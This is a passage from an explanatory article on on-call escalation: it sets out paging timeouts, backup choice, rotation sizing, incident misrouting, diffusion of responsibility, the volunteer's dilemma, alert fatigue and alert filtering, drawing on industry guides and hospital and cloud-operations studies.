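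The model also gives a reason to doubt PagerDuty's argument that someone who hasn't answered in five minutes probably can't. After five minutes of silence, the chance that the primary will never answer is 0.1 divided by 0.27, or 37%, so the primary will probably still answer. The argument holds for a quicker team. If the mean delay were two minutes, the chance of no answer would be 58%. A team can find out which case applies by counting how often the primary acknowledges a page, or tries to, after it has escalated to the backup.

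Wake-ups do have a measurable downside. PagerDuty's *The Cost of Increasing Incidents* reports that the median user has two interruptions a month outside working hours, while the users it classes as burned out have 19. Users who worked more outside normal hours were also more likely to disappear from the platform, which PagerDuty treats as a sign that they left their jobs. This is a correlation, and accounts disappear for other reasons too. Still, a team with 20 night pages a month would page its secondary about five times with a five-minute timeout and 11 times with a two-minute one, nine of them needlessly. If the same engineer were the secondary all month, those 11 pages alone would put them well above PagerDuty's median.

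### Three levels in 13 minutes

A 99.99% target allows about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter, which must cover the wait for an answer and everything else. At the online shop, detection, the walk to the laptop and the rollback took 15 minutes, so the shop would have missed its target with any escalation timeout, even if the engineer had acknowledged the page instantly.

Suppose the shop automates most of the rollback and cuts it from ten minutes to three. The 15 minutes become eight, which leaves five for somebody to acknowledge. With a timeout of five minutes or more, only the primary has a chance to answer within those five minutes, and the shop misses its limit in 27% of total outages. With a two-minute timeout, the service pages the levels at minutes 0, 2 and 4, and the chance of no answer by minute 5 falls to 8.7%. With a one-minute timeout, it falls to 3.9%. The same figures apply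 to incident.io's two recommendations for a team that has promised to acknowledge within five minutes. If the team escalates at minute six, it breaks its promise 27% of the time, and escalating at minute two cuts that by two-thirds.

To give the tertiary even three minutes to answer, the service must page them by minute 2, which requires one-minute timeouts. One minute is the shortest timeout PagerDuty allows, and at that setting, 64 incidents in 100 wake the secondary even though the primary was going to answer. One-minute timeouts may not even achieve the 3.9%, because the page can move on before the primary's phone rings, and S(t) then falls more slowly than in the model. A team that uses very short timeouts therefore has to put the phone call first in the message sequence.

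Few faults are this urgent. One that breaks a tenth of payments leaves about 130 minutes instead of 13. Even with 15-minute timeouts, the tertiary would hear about it with more than an hour and a half left. A team can keep the one- or two-minute timeouts for systems whose failure stops everything, and wait 15 minutes before waking a backup for the rest.

The multiplication behind all these percentages is correct only if the primary's silence doesn't make the secondary's silence more likely. A failed phone network or a fault in the paging service can silence all three responders together, and in that case the true risk at minute 15 is far higher than 0.4%.

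## Who is asked next, and whether to ask one person or several

An escalation policy specifies whom to ask next as well as how long to wait. The usual backups are another engineer from the same team, an engineer from a related team, a manager, and a duty officer who may have no technical training. They differ in how much they can do once reached, and in how many staff a company needs to keep each kind of backup available.

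### The usual backups

Most secondaries come from the primary's own team. *DeepTriage* (2020), a paper on incidents in Microsoft's cloud services, describes a roster with one primary and one secondary, whom the incident system calls if the primary doesn't answer an urgent page. PagerDuty does the same for its own engineers and runs the secondary schedule a week behind the primary one, so last week's primary is this week's secondary and still remembers last week's faults. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, a guide by an engineer with more than 15 years in such rotations, recommends the opposite order. For a team of four, the two schedules look like this:

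| Week | Primary | Secondary, PagerDuty's order | Secondary, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Dana | Bob |
| 2 | Bob | Alice | Charlie |
| 3 | Charlie | Bob | Dana |
| 4 | Dana | Charlie | Alice |

With PagerDuty's order the backup is better informed, whereas with the opposite order the primary is, because Bob has spent week 1 following Alice's incidents before he takes over. The primary answers most pages, so the opposite order probably helps in more incidents, while PagerDuty's order helps when several minutes have already passed without an answer. Both orders put each engineer on duty for two weeks in a row, but under PagerDuty's, the backup expected to wake up when the primary doesn't has just had a week of broken nights.

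A related team can also provide the backup. Some secondaries at Google only catch pages the primary misses, and two related teams often do this for each other, so neither has to run a separate secondary rotation. The partner team usually knows the system less well, but sometimes it knows it better. When a new Google team in Mountain View took over as primary for three services from a team in Kirkland, the Kirkland engineers stayed on as backup.

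Escalation tends to reach managers at the third level. PagerDuty's third level typically includes the engineering manager, the technical lead and the product owner, and its most critical systems may have a fourth level of senior engineering leaders. At GitLab, an alert about GitLab.com that the engineer on call misses goes to an incident manager, whose main job is to find people. GitLab also tells engineers to page this manager when they don't understand a fault, and the manager then looks for a colleague with the right expertise. According to GitLab's *Incident Manager On Call onboarding*, if a specialist hasn't acknowledged a page within 15 minutes, the incident manager has to reach that person some other way or find somebody else.

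For certain alerts, GitLab first pages the team that owns the failing part of the site. If nobody on that team answers, the page goes to the engineer on call for the whole site, who knows all of it moderately well but knows that part less well than the team does.

GOV.UK's engineering page *PagerDuty*, named after the paging product, lists three escalation steps: a primary engineer, a secondary engineer, and a member of the programme team who "might not be technical". The programme team member probably can't repair the website, but can keep phoning engineers until one answers. They need a list of phone numbers because the paging stops once they acknowledge the alert.

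GOV.UK tests its whole escalation chain every Wednesday morning. A drill alert pages the primary, who escalates it to the secondary, who escalates it to the programme team member, who closes it. This checks that the service can phone all three people, but only during office hours, when they expect the call.

### How many engineers a rotation needs

Google lets on-call duty take up at most 25% of an engineer's time. A team at a single site that always has a primary and a secondary on duty must fill two places every week, or eight week-long shifts every four weeks. Each engineer may work only one of those eight, so the team needs eight people:

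```
minimum team size = places to fill / maximum share of time on call
                  = 2 / 0.25
                  = 8
```

Companies rarely draw all three levels from one team because of the same arithmetic. A dedicated tertiary would raise the minimum to 12 engineers, whereas using a manager who is already on the list doesn't raise it. Two teams can lower the minimum to four engineers each if each team's primary is also the other's secondary, because each team then has only one position to fill under the 25% rule.

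Google sets a minimum of six engineers per site for a service that two sites share, with each site working while the other sleeps. Its reasons are the 25% rule and the need for a critical mass of engineers on a team. The 25% rule alone would require only four per site. With six engineers filling two on-call positions, each is on duty one week in three for 12 hours a day, or a sixth of all hours.

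Google's later chapter on the subject sets the bare minimum at eight engineers for a single site, or five at each of several sites. It then adds one per site to cover absences, making nine or six per site. When one person is on long leave, everyone else's share of on-call time rises to 2/7, or 29%, in a team of eight, but is only 25% in a team of nine.

Teams can also be too large. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely handle live systems lose touch with them and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. With two people on call at a time, a 13-week quarter has 26 week-long shifts, so a single-site team of more than 26 can't give everyone a shift.

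The two-site arrangement needs 12 people instead of eight or nine, but it eliminates night shifts, which Google considers harmful to health. Few small companies can afford either arrangement. If the online shop has three engineers, each is on duty one week in three with only a primary, or two weeks in three with both a primary and a secondary. A founder or manager may be the only second-level backup such a shop can sustain, even if that person can do little more than drive to the engineer's house.

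### What a backup needs besides being awake

The shop's engineer ended the outage with a rollback. To do the same, her backup would need to know that a bad release was the likely cause, have access to the live system, and be allowed to reverse a colleague's work without asking.

Knowledge takes the longest to acquire. Most of Google's reliability teams expect new employees to need three to nine months to get ready for on-call duty. On the Mountain View team, newcomers worked through about two dozen topics, including how to undo a bad release and how to steer users' requests away from failing machines. They role-played recent incidents, then shadowed experienced colleagues' shifts before taking their own. Google also attaches a page of debugging suggestions and possible remedies to nearly every alert. These pages help a backup from another team most, since the primary already knows much of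 what they contain.

Access is simpler, but a login can expire and a laptop can be left at home, so the laptop that Google's engineers keep within reach must already be logged in. The primary and the secondary can also both be out of reach for ordinary reasons. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation* gives a first-hand account of a responder who couldn't have handled a page during a 30-minute commute by bus and train. When on call as primary, the responder checked that the secondary wasn't travelling at the same time, and sent a message before and after each journey.

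Authority matters most when the obvious fix affects somebody else's work. GitLab gives permission in advance for the most common case. Its on-call engineers may reverse any recently changed feature flag, a switch that turns part of the software on or off, "without asking for permission and without hesitation". Undoing a whole release requires a check that the release is eligible. A backup without standing permission has to wake a second person to ask for it, which in effect escalates the page a second time.

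A manager often has the authority to act but not the knowledge, and a knowledgeable engineer from a partner team may not have a login. PagerDuty also says the secondary should be someone the primary feels safe with. It wants primaries to escalate manually as early as possible when they are stuck or just uncomfortable, and people delay if they expect to be scolded.

### When the page reaches the wrong team

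A backup who can't fix the fault has to pass the incident to someone else. Researchers have measured the delay from these transfers mainly at Microsoft, where an incident may belong to any of hundreds or thousands of teams.

Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, studied 20 of the company's online systems. The share of incidents that engineers reassigned at least once ranged from 4% to 92%, and in five systems it exceeded 40%. For each system, the researchers compared how long incidents with and without a reassignment took to reach the right team. On average, reassignment multiplied the time by about ten. The results also varied with severity, which Microsoft grades from 0 for the worst incidents to 4 for the mildest:

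| Severity | Incidents reassigned | Multiple of the time to reach the right team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 15.2 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 11.4 |
| 2 | 27.8% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 26.3% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 14.8% | 27.1 |

In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) also found a tenfold difference, this time in how long misrouted incidents took to resolve compared with correctly routed ones. They examined nine months of records from the team that runs the physical network in Microsoft's data centres. They warn that the comparison is probably biased, since a fault that confuses the first team may be a harder fault. The bias seems large, because sending the misrouted incidents straight to the network team would have cut the time to mitigation by more than half for only 20% of them. If the transfers caused the whole tenfold difference, the typical saving would be nearer 90%.

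They also read 200 rerouted incidents in depth to see why the wrong people became involved. In 122 of them, engineers had called in at least one team whose equipment the failing system depended on, which was reasonable, but that team's equipment wasn't the cause. In 28, the customer had caused the problem, and Microsoft's teams ruled themselves out one by one before anyone realized it. When one customer couldn't open a shared folder, for example, Microsoft's engineers checked storage, network links and their own firewalls before they found that the customer had misconfigured a firewall.

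An alert from a monitoring system is more likely than a person's complaint to go to the right team first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90.7% of the incidents detected by monitors in Microsoft's generative AI services reached the right team at the first attempt, while engineers reassigned 14.3% of those reported by people. The monitor puts the name of the failing service in the title, but a customer can usually describe only the symptom. *Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested software that reads the incident and chooses the team. In six services, the average time to reach the right team was between 18% and 91% shorter in the three months after the software was introduced than in the three months before, though other changes in those months may have contributed.

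These delays are a reason for an escalation policy to page all of the team's own engineers before anyone outside the team. A backup who doesn't know the system will probably have to transfer the incident, but paging one is still worthwhile if nobody on the team answers.

At Microsoft, all teams join the most severe incidents, so nobody has to choose whom to ask. Gao and colleagues calculate that perfect routing would therefore shorten those incidents by only 0.15%, compared with 47% for medium-severity ones.

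### Paging several people at once

Paging everyone at once looks like the safest policy for smaller teams too. In the earlier example, each responder had a 27% chance of not having answered after five minutes. If the service pages three such people together and they behave independently, the chance that none of them has answered by then is 0.27 cubed, or about 2%. However, every incident then wakes three people.

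The calculation assumes that each person responds as readily as if nobody else had been paged. If people relax when they know others were paged too, the advantage of paging several shrinks. Paging two people would be worse than paging one only if each person's chance of not answering rose from 27% to more than 52%, since 0.52 squared is about 0.27. For three people, it would have to rise above 65%. Those are large changes, but a study of doctors found one of about that size.

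Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, followed alerts at a US veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. From November 2007 to June 2008, the clinics carried out 123,638 outpatient imaging tests. Radiologists marked 1,196 results as critically abnormal, and each triggered an electronic alert to the clinician who had ordered the test. If that clinician was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, the system also alerted the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard.

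The researchers counted an alert as acknowledged if any recipient opened it within two weeks. They then looked for evidence of action within four weeks, such as a further test or a call to the patient. The person who read the medical records didn't know which alerts had been opened. If the records showed no action, the researchers phoned the clinician to ask.

| | Alerts | Nobody opened the alert | No timely follow-up |
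|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician alerted | 589 | 71 (12.0%) | 39 (6.6%) |
| Two clinicians alerted | 607 | 146 (24.0%) | 53 (8.7%) |
| All | 1,196 | 217 (18.1%) | 92 (7.7%) |

Alerts to two people went unopened twice as often as alerts to one. If each of the two recipients had been as likely to open the alert as a lone recipient, independently of the other, only about 1.4% of these double alerts would have gone unopened. The odds of an alert going unopened (unopened alerts divided by opened ones) were 2.3 times as high for double alerts. After adjustment for the kind of clinician, the kind of test and other differences, they were 2.02 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.36).

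The evidence on follow-up is weaker. The raw difference between 8.7% and 6.6% could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of missing follow-up were 1.99 times as high with two recipients (interval 1.06 to 3.48), so this finding depends heavily on the statistical model.

Opening the alert also made little difference. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of acknowledged alerts and 9.7% of unacknowledged ones, a gap that could again be due to chance. Some clinicians read the result in the patient's file without clicking on the alert, while others opened the alert and did nothing. Of the 92 results without timely follow-up, 26 led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those were cancer.

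Singh and colleagues suggest that each doctor may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The researchers didn't set out to interview clinicians, but seven of those they telephoned volunteered that the follow-up was somebody else's job.

Double alerts weren't assigned at random, so the study can't show that the second recipient caused the lack of response. The hospital sent them when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the test, and such people are harder to reach. Trainees left 49% of their alerts unopened, compared with 14% for senior doctors, and many were in the clinic for only half a day to a day every two weeks. Statistical adjustment can't fully solve this problem because the hospital's rules required two alerts for every trainee's test, which left no trainees with single alerts for comparison.

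The conditions also differ from those of an engineer on call. The clinicians had two weeks to open a silent message in a long list, and the system didn't pass an ignored alert to anyone else. An engineer's phone rings, the timeout is a few minutes, and colleagues can check whether somebody has acknowledged the page. These differences should make diffusion of responsibility weaker and shorter-lived among engineers. The study does show that a second recipient can fail to provide the protection predicted by multiplying each person's chance of missing the message, even when the message concerns a possible cancer, but it doesn't measure how much of that protection a team of engineers would lose.

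Direct contact looked much more effective. When the radiologist also spoke to a clinician and the patient wasn't admitted to hospital, 1.5% of results lacked timely follow-up, compared with 11.3% for the electronic alert alone. Urgency must explain part of that gap, since emergencies were the only results radiologists had to call about. But a phone call also makes it clear to one particular person that they are the one who has been told.

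### The volunteer's dilemma

When several people are paged, each can leave it to the others, even if they all want the fault repaired and nobody is confused. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this as a game. N people each gain U if at least one of them helps, and anyone who helps loses K, which is smaller than U. They decide at the same time, without talking. At the online shop, U is what a working checkout is worth to each engineer, and K is the unpleasantness of getting out of bed.

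Suppose that each person stays silent with probability q. Alice hears her phone and compares two choices:

```
if she answers:        U − K
if she stays silent:   U × (1 − q^(N−1))
```

Staying silent costs her nothing, but she gets U only if at least one of the other N − 1 people answers. If answering were the better choice, everybody would answer, and Alice could safely go back to sleep. If silence were better, nobody would answer, and she ought to get up. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing their behaviour alone, when the two choices are worth exactly the same:

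```
U − K = U − U × q^(N−1)
q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))
chance that nobody answers = q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))
```

The next table shows the results for an engineer who values her sleep a quarter as much as a working checkout, except for the last column, which is for an engineer who values it a tenth as much.

| People paged | Each stays silent, K/U = 0.25 | Nobody answers, K/U = 0.25 | Nobody answers, K/U = 0.1 |
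|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 86% | 21.4% | 7.7% |

*Let George Do It*, a later paper on the game, also explains why adding people makes it more likely that nobody answers. Each newcomer is another possible volunteer but makes everyone else less likely to volunteer, and the second effect is stronger. However large the group, though, the chance that nobody answers never rises above K/U.

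A person paged alone doesn't face this dilemma. If only Alice is paged, she gets nothing by staying silent and U − K by answering, so she always answers if she can. If, as in the earlier example, one person in ten can't answer because of a dead phone or very deep sleep, paging Alice alone fails 10% of the time. The percentages in the table still hold for groups, because those who can answer make up for those who can't. With K/U at 0.25, paging two people is better than paging one (6.3% against 10%), but paging three is worse. With K/U at 0.1, even a group of ten does slightly better than Alice alone. The choice depends on how much the team minds being woken compared with how much it cares about the fault, which is one more reason not to page people about trivial things.

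Unlike Diekmann's players, real engineers can see that nobody has acknowledged the page and change their minds a minute later, so they are more likely to lose time than to leave the fault unattended all night. They also have to see each other the next day. In laboratory versions of the game, individuals do help less often in larger groups, but contrary to the formula, larger groups have generally not been more likely to end up with nobody helping.

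The formula's predictions are even less realistic when people differ. Suppose Alice is awake at her desk, with K/U at 0.1, and Bob is asleep, with K/U at 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, each person's chance of staying silent must make the other indifferent between answering and not answering, so Bob's is 0.1 and Alice's is 0.5. Bob would get up for nine pages in ten, while Alice would ignore half of them. People in experiments behave more sensibly. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* that differences between members help a group solve the problem. When one person is the obvious candidate, everyone can guess who will act.

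### Why a named owner helps

Even if all the engineers are alike, they need some way to agree on who will answer, and a duty roster settles this in advance. The game has other equilibria besides the one in which everybody gambles. If the roster leads everyone to expect Alice to answer and the rest to stay in bed, nobody has a reason to do anything else, because Alice knows that the fault would go unrepaired without her, and the others know that she will handle it. The checkout gets repaired whenever Alice is able to answer, and only one person loses sleep.

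Escalation weakens the arrangement a little, because Alice knows that Bob's phone will ring if she ignores hers. Let D be the harm to her from the extra delay, and P the penalty for missing a page, such as an awkward conversation or a mark on her record. If she stays silent, she now gets U − D − P, so she gets up only if K is less than D + P. A shorter timeout reduces D, which gives a half-awake primary slightly more reason to ignore the page. PagerDuty warns that a secondary may get irked at having to cover for the primary.

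Companies can compensate for this by raising P or lowering K. Google gives its engineers money or time off for on-call duty outside working hours, so they have already agreed to get up when paged. Heavy penalties would also raise P, but they would discourage a struggling primary from asking for help. None of these incentives help if the primary never hears the phone, and the only remedy then is the secondary.

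It is therefore sensible to page one named person, then another, and to broadcast only if neither answers. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation* recommends that if both the primary and the secondary miss a page, the service should page everyone on the team at that site, and only then people at the other site, starting with last week's primary. By the time of the broadcast, two named owners have failed to answer, so getting any response matters more than the risk that each person leaves it to the others. The author had seen only a handful of pages get that far in more than 15 years.

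When a fault is serious enough that several people must wake at once, the message can still name one of them as the person responsible for handling it. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals publish a rule stating which of two doctors has to act.

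## Alert fatigue and how it spreads up the chain

Alert fatigue is the habit of responding slowly, or not at all, after too many alerts that needed no action. It can lead an engineer to ignore a page even when she knows that she alone is responsible for it. It differs from overload, which is too much real work. An engineer with five genuine faults in one shift will reach the fifth one late even if every alert was accurate, and deleting alerts won't help her. Alert fatigue also differs from lost sleep, which slows people down whether or not the page that woke them was genuine. A pointless page at 3 a.m. adds to both, so they often occur together.

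Researchers often blur these distinctions. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications about hospitals, where the usual term is alarm fatigue, and found that many did not fully define it. Their proposed working definition combines reduced responsiveness with sensory overload and emotional strain, so a questionnaire based on it can pick up exhaustion in nurses who still answer every alarm.

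### How a slow response becomes a habit

False alerts can outnumber real ones even when the rule behind them is accurate. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that a good detector still produces too many false alerts if real attacks are rare. Suppose the online shop checks for failed payments once a minute, and one check in 1,000 raises an alert by mistake. A 30-day month has 43,200 checks, so the shop gets about 43 false alerts. If it has two real faults that month and the rule catches both, about 96% of its alerts are false.

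An engineer who gets up for all 45 pages finds the checkout working 43 times. In the volunteer's dilemma, if K is the value of the sleep she loses and U is the value of a working checkout, a page that is real with probability p is worth answering only if p × U is greater than K. If she values her sleep a quarter as much as a working checkout, more than a quarter of the pages have to be real. Here only 4% are, and she also knows that a secondary will be paged for the ones she misses.

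Few people consciously work out that they can probably ignore an alert. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) describes a conditioned inattention in which clinicians come to assume that any given alarm probably isn't life-threatening. The same habit can form in people who approve a long run of harmless requests from an AI agent. Google warns its engineers that when an alert has gone off three times in a week because of somebody else's system, it is tempting to assume the same cause the fourth time. Acknowledgement times would not reveal this mistake, because an engineer may acknowledge the page within a minute and still overlook a new fault.

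### What happens when a hospital alarm sounds

Most of the research on fatigue comes from hospitals, and much of it records opinions. Michels and colleagues counted 16 uses of questionnaires but only six studies with observation or direct measurement, and some of those six counted alarms without timing anyone's response. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* asked 70 nurses at a German university hospital to rate their own fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites earlier research in which 75 to 79% of intensive care nurses reported stress and disturbed sleep because of alarms. These reports are a good reason to make wards quieter, but they don't show how long patients wait for a response.

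In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied how nurses responded to alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. They attached small cameras to the monitors of ten infants and took a picture every five seconds. In 2,369 hours, the equipment raised 5,967 critical alarms, all of which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. When no nurse was already in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms. The median time for those arrivals was 55 seconds.

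The most common alarm, for low blood oxygen, lasted a median of 10 seconds, so it was usually over before a nurse could have reached the room. In a questionnaire, most nurses called the critical alarms relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. They usually checked the handheld device first and considered what they knew about the infant, so they weren't simply ignoring the alarms they didn't respond to in person. The odds that a nurse would come rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted. The study shows how selective nurses are, but it had no comparison group with fewer false alarms, so it can't show that false alarms made them selective.

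A larger study, reported in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), comes closer to testing the cause. Bonafide and colleagues filmed the care of 100 patients at a children's hospital. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, or one in 235. The median response time was 10.4 minutes overall, but 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses in 8.8. Nurses also responded about twice as fast if earlier alarms had needed intervention. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses judge by intuition how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening, and respond faster when they think it more likely.

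However, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. This contradicts an earlier study by Bonafide's group, in which responses slowed as that number rose. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found only one other study that related alarm load to response time. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms had no measurable effect.

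The conflicting results weaken the idea of a learned habit less than they seem to. A nurse who has learned over several years that only one alarm in 235 matters has little reason to change her mind after two more hours of false alarms. Such learning would explain the gap between new and experienced nurses, although new nurses may also hurry because they are nervous.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) helps to separate fatigue from overload. It examined how 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York responded to almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders, such as one for an overdue vaccine. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share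 of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months, which doesn't fit the learning account. But six is a small number, and clinicians who already distrusted the system may have treated the new reminders like the old ones from the first day. In an earlier study that their paper cites, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

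### Faulty alert rules at Huawei Cloud

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied where needless alerts come from in software operations. They analysed more than four million alerts that 2,010 rules had produced at Huawei Cloud over two years. They picked out the 30% of rules whose alerts took longest to process, and every hour in which one region had more than 200 alerts, which they estimated was the most a team could handle. Experienced engineers helped them confirm six faulty patterns, and they surveyed 18 engineers on how much each pattern hindered diagnosis.

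| Pattern | What goes wrong | Opinion of the 18 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name | A title such as "Instance x is abnormal" gives no clue to the fault | All see an effect, 11 a large one |
| Misleading severity | A trivial alert looks urgent, or an urgent one trivial | 16 see an effect |
| Outdated rule | A busy processor raises an alert although customers notice nothing | 13 see a large effect |
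| Transient or toggling alert | The alert soon clears by itself, or keeps starting and stopping | 17 see an effect |
| Repeating alert | One rule fires over and over, sometimes for hours | 17 see an effect |
| Cascading alerts | One failure triggers alerts in all the systems that depend on it | All see an effect |

During one alert storm, 200 rules triggered 2,751 alerts between 7:00 and 11:59 a.m. A single warning of the lowest severity made up about 30% of the alerts each hour. Such storms happened weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said the storms greatly fatigued them. An important alert can get lost among the others, as happened at PagerDuty when 18 of 19 urgent pages hid the main fault.

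The alerts and their patterns come from Huawei's records, but the evidence for fatigue is the engineers' opinion. Yang and colleagues didn't compare how quickly engineers responded to good and bad alerts. The processing times can't show whether bad alerts caused fatigue either, because the researchers used slow processing to select the suspect rules.

### How the load reaches the secondary

An escalation policy treats a page that the primary ignored exactly like one that she slept through. When the timeout ends, the secondary's phone rings. In the earlier model, a responder answers at all with probability 0.9, after a mean delay of 3 minutes. Suppose that fatigue cuts that probability to 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration. With a five-minute timeout, the share of pages that reach the secondary becomes:

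```
without fatigue:   0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−5/3) = 0.27
with fatigue:      0.4 + 0.6 × e^(−5/3) = 0.51
```

The secondary's load almost doubles although the systems are no less reliable than before. If the extra pages then teach the secondary the same habit, the tertiary's load grows too:

| Who is fatigued | Pages that reach the secondary | Pages that reach the tertiary | Unanswered after 15 minutes |
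|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Primary | 51% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Primary and secondary | 51% | 21.6% | 4.6% |
| All three | 51% | 21.6% | 8.7% |

In most teams the secondary won't take long to start ignoring pages too, because the engineers take turns in both roles. If the system sends 100 pages a week, an engineer who spends one week as primary and one as secondary gets 151 pages instead of 127.

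The secondary can also get a higher share of needless pages than the primary. Suppose that 20 of the 100 pages are real, and that the primary, like the nurses, can often tell which ones. She answers 90% of the real pages but only about half of the needless ones, which gives 60% overall. After five minutes, about 5 real pages and 46 needless ones have escalated to the secondary. Only about one in ten of the secondary's pages is real, compared with one in five of the primary's, so the secondary has even more reason to stop answering.

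A longer timeout does little about this. With 15 minutes instead of five, 40% of the fatigued primary's pages still reach the secondary, compared with 11% for a primary without fatigue, because waiting doesn't help with pages that she will never answer.

Hospitals face the same problem if they copy escalation from software companies. In the Dutch unit, 52% of nurses wanted their alarms to go to a partner nurse while they were busy. Shah and Senapati criticise hospitals where an alarm that nobody answers at the central station goes no further. Their proposed system would pass only life-threatening alarms up a timed chain. They haven't tested it, but filtering alarms before escalating them makes sense, since otherwise a second nurse would get all the first nurse's false alarms.

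### Sending fewer pages

Deleting alerts that need no action reduces the secondary's load even if nobody's habits improve. If the team with 100 pages a week deletes 60 of the 80 needless ones, about 17 pages reach the secondary instead of 51, and 5 of those 17 are real. If the primary also goes back to answering 90% of her pages, the number reaching the secondary falls to 11.

There is little evidence that people recover in this way. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after its nurses took a course on adjusting alarms. False alarms fell by 53.8%, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. But the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, while the number of true alarms nearly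 doubled. A course on alarm settings shouldn't make patients sicker, so probably either the unit had different patients in the second period or the observers classified alarms differently. The study had no control group to help determine which.

*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* measured response times before and after a similar effort in two intensive care units and found no improvement. The mean rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 in the other. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because the analysis excluded every response slower than 20 seconds, the kind fatigue would produce.

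*AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that filters alerts, groups the rest and summarises them for engineers. On one gaming platform, the average time to recover from a fault fell from 156 minutes to 21, the most impressive figure from software. The system also identifies likely causes and recommends repairs, which could explain much of the improvement even if the engineers were as fatigued as before. It proposed over 300 changes to the alert rules, and the engineers adopted nearly 100, so people who knew the rules agreed that many were faulty.

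Grouping related alerts is a remedy for the repeating and cascading patterns. Google recommends adjusting a noisy rule until each incident produces about one alert, and lets engineers silence duplicates while they work. Results from primary care support this, since repeated alerts for the same patient were associated with lower acceptance. Engineers at Huawei considered both grouping and blocking effective, but Yang and colleagues note that engineers can judge the effect only by feel.

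Google also sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because it found that an average incident takes six hours of work, including diagnosis, repair, a written review and bug fixes. This limit mainly protects engineers from overload. An engineer could dismiss a dozen false pages in 12 minutes, but after that she would be much more likely to think that pages don't matter. Google addresses this problem separately by requiring that every page be one a person can act on, and it expects most shifts to have no incidents.

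A third page in a shift still goes through. If a team exceeds the ceiling for, say, a quarter, managers have to reduce the load, and in extreme cases the reliability engineers can return on-call duty to the software's developers until the system improves. Google bases the number on its own experience and reports no trial of it. A team that adopts the ceiling should also count the secondary's pages. At two pages per shift, the secondary gets about one every two shifts if the primary is well, and one every shift if she is fatigued.

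### When a filter hides a real fault

Any alert that a team deletes might have been the first sign of something serious. In a randomised trial from the 2016 review, lowering the blood oxygen level that set off the alarm from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61% among patients recovering from anaesthesia. But 6% of patients with the lower setting had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% of patients with the standard setting.

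Accuracy figures for automatic filters can hide this risk. AlertGuardian classifies whether each one-minute period needs an engineer to act, with 98% accuracy. If only ten of the 1,440 minutes in a day needed action, a filter that suppressed every alert would be 99.3% accurate. A team choosing a filter needs to know the share of real faults whose alerts it suppresses.

The model gives a rough limit for that share. If all three responders are fatigued, the chance that none of them ever answers a page is 0.4 cubed, or 6.4%, compared with 0.1% without fatigue. A filter that restores everyone's habits therefore helps as long as it hides fewer than about six in 100 real faults. The true limit is lower, because fatigued responders still recognise some of the serious pages, and an unanswered page at least leaves a record that somebody can find in the morning.

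Filters also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting computer attacks. When a rule fires too often, its maintainers add an exclusion. One rule, for example, detected the deletion of a security program's scheduled tasks. Upgrading the program also deleted them, so the maintainers excluded deletions by the computer's own account. Across the collection, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a type of attack.

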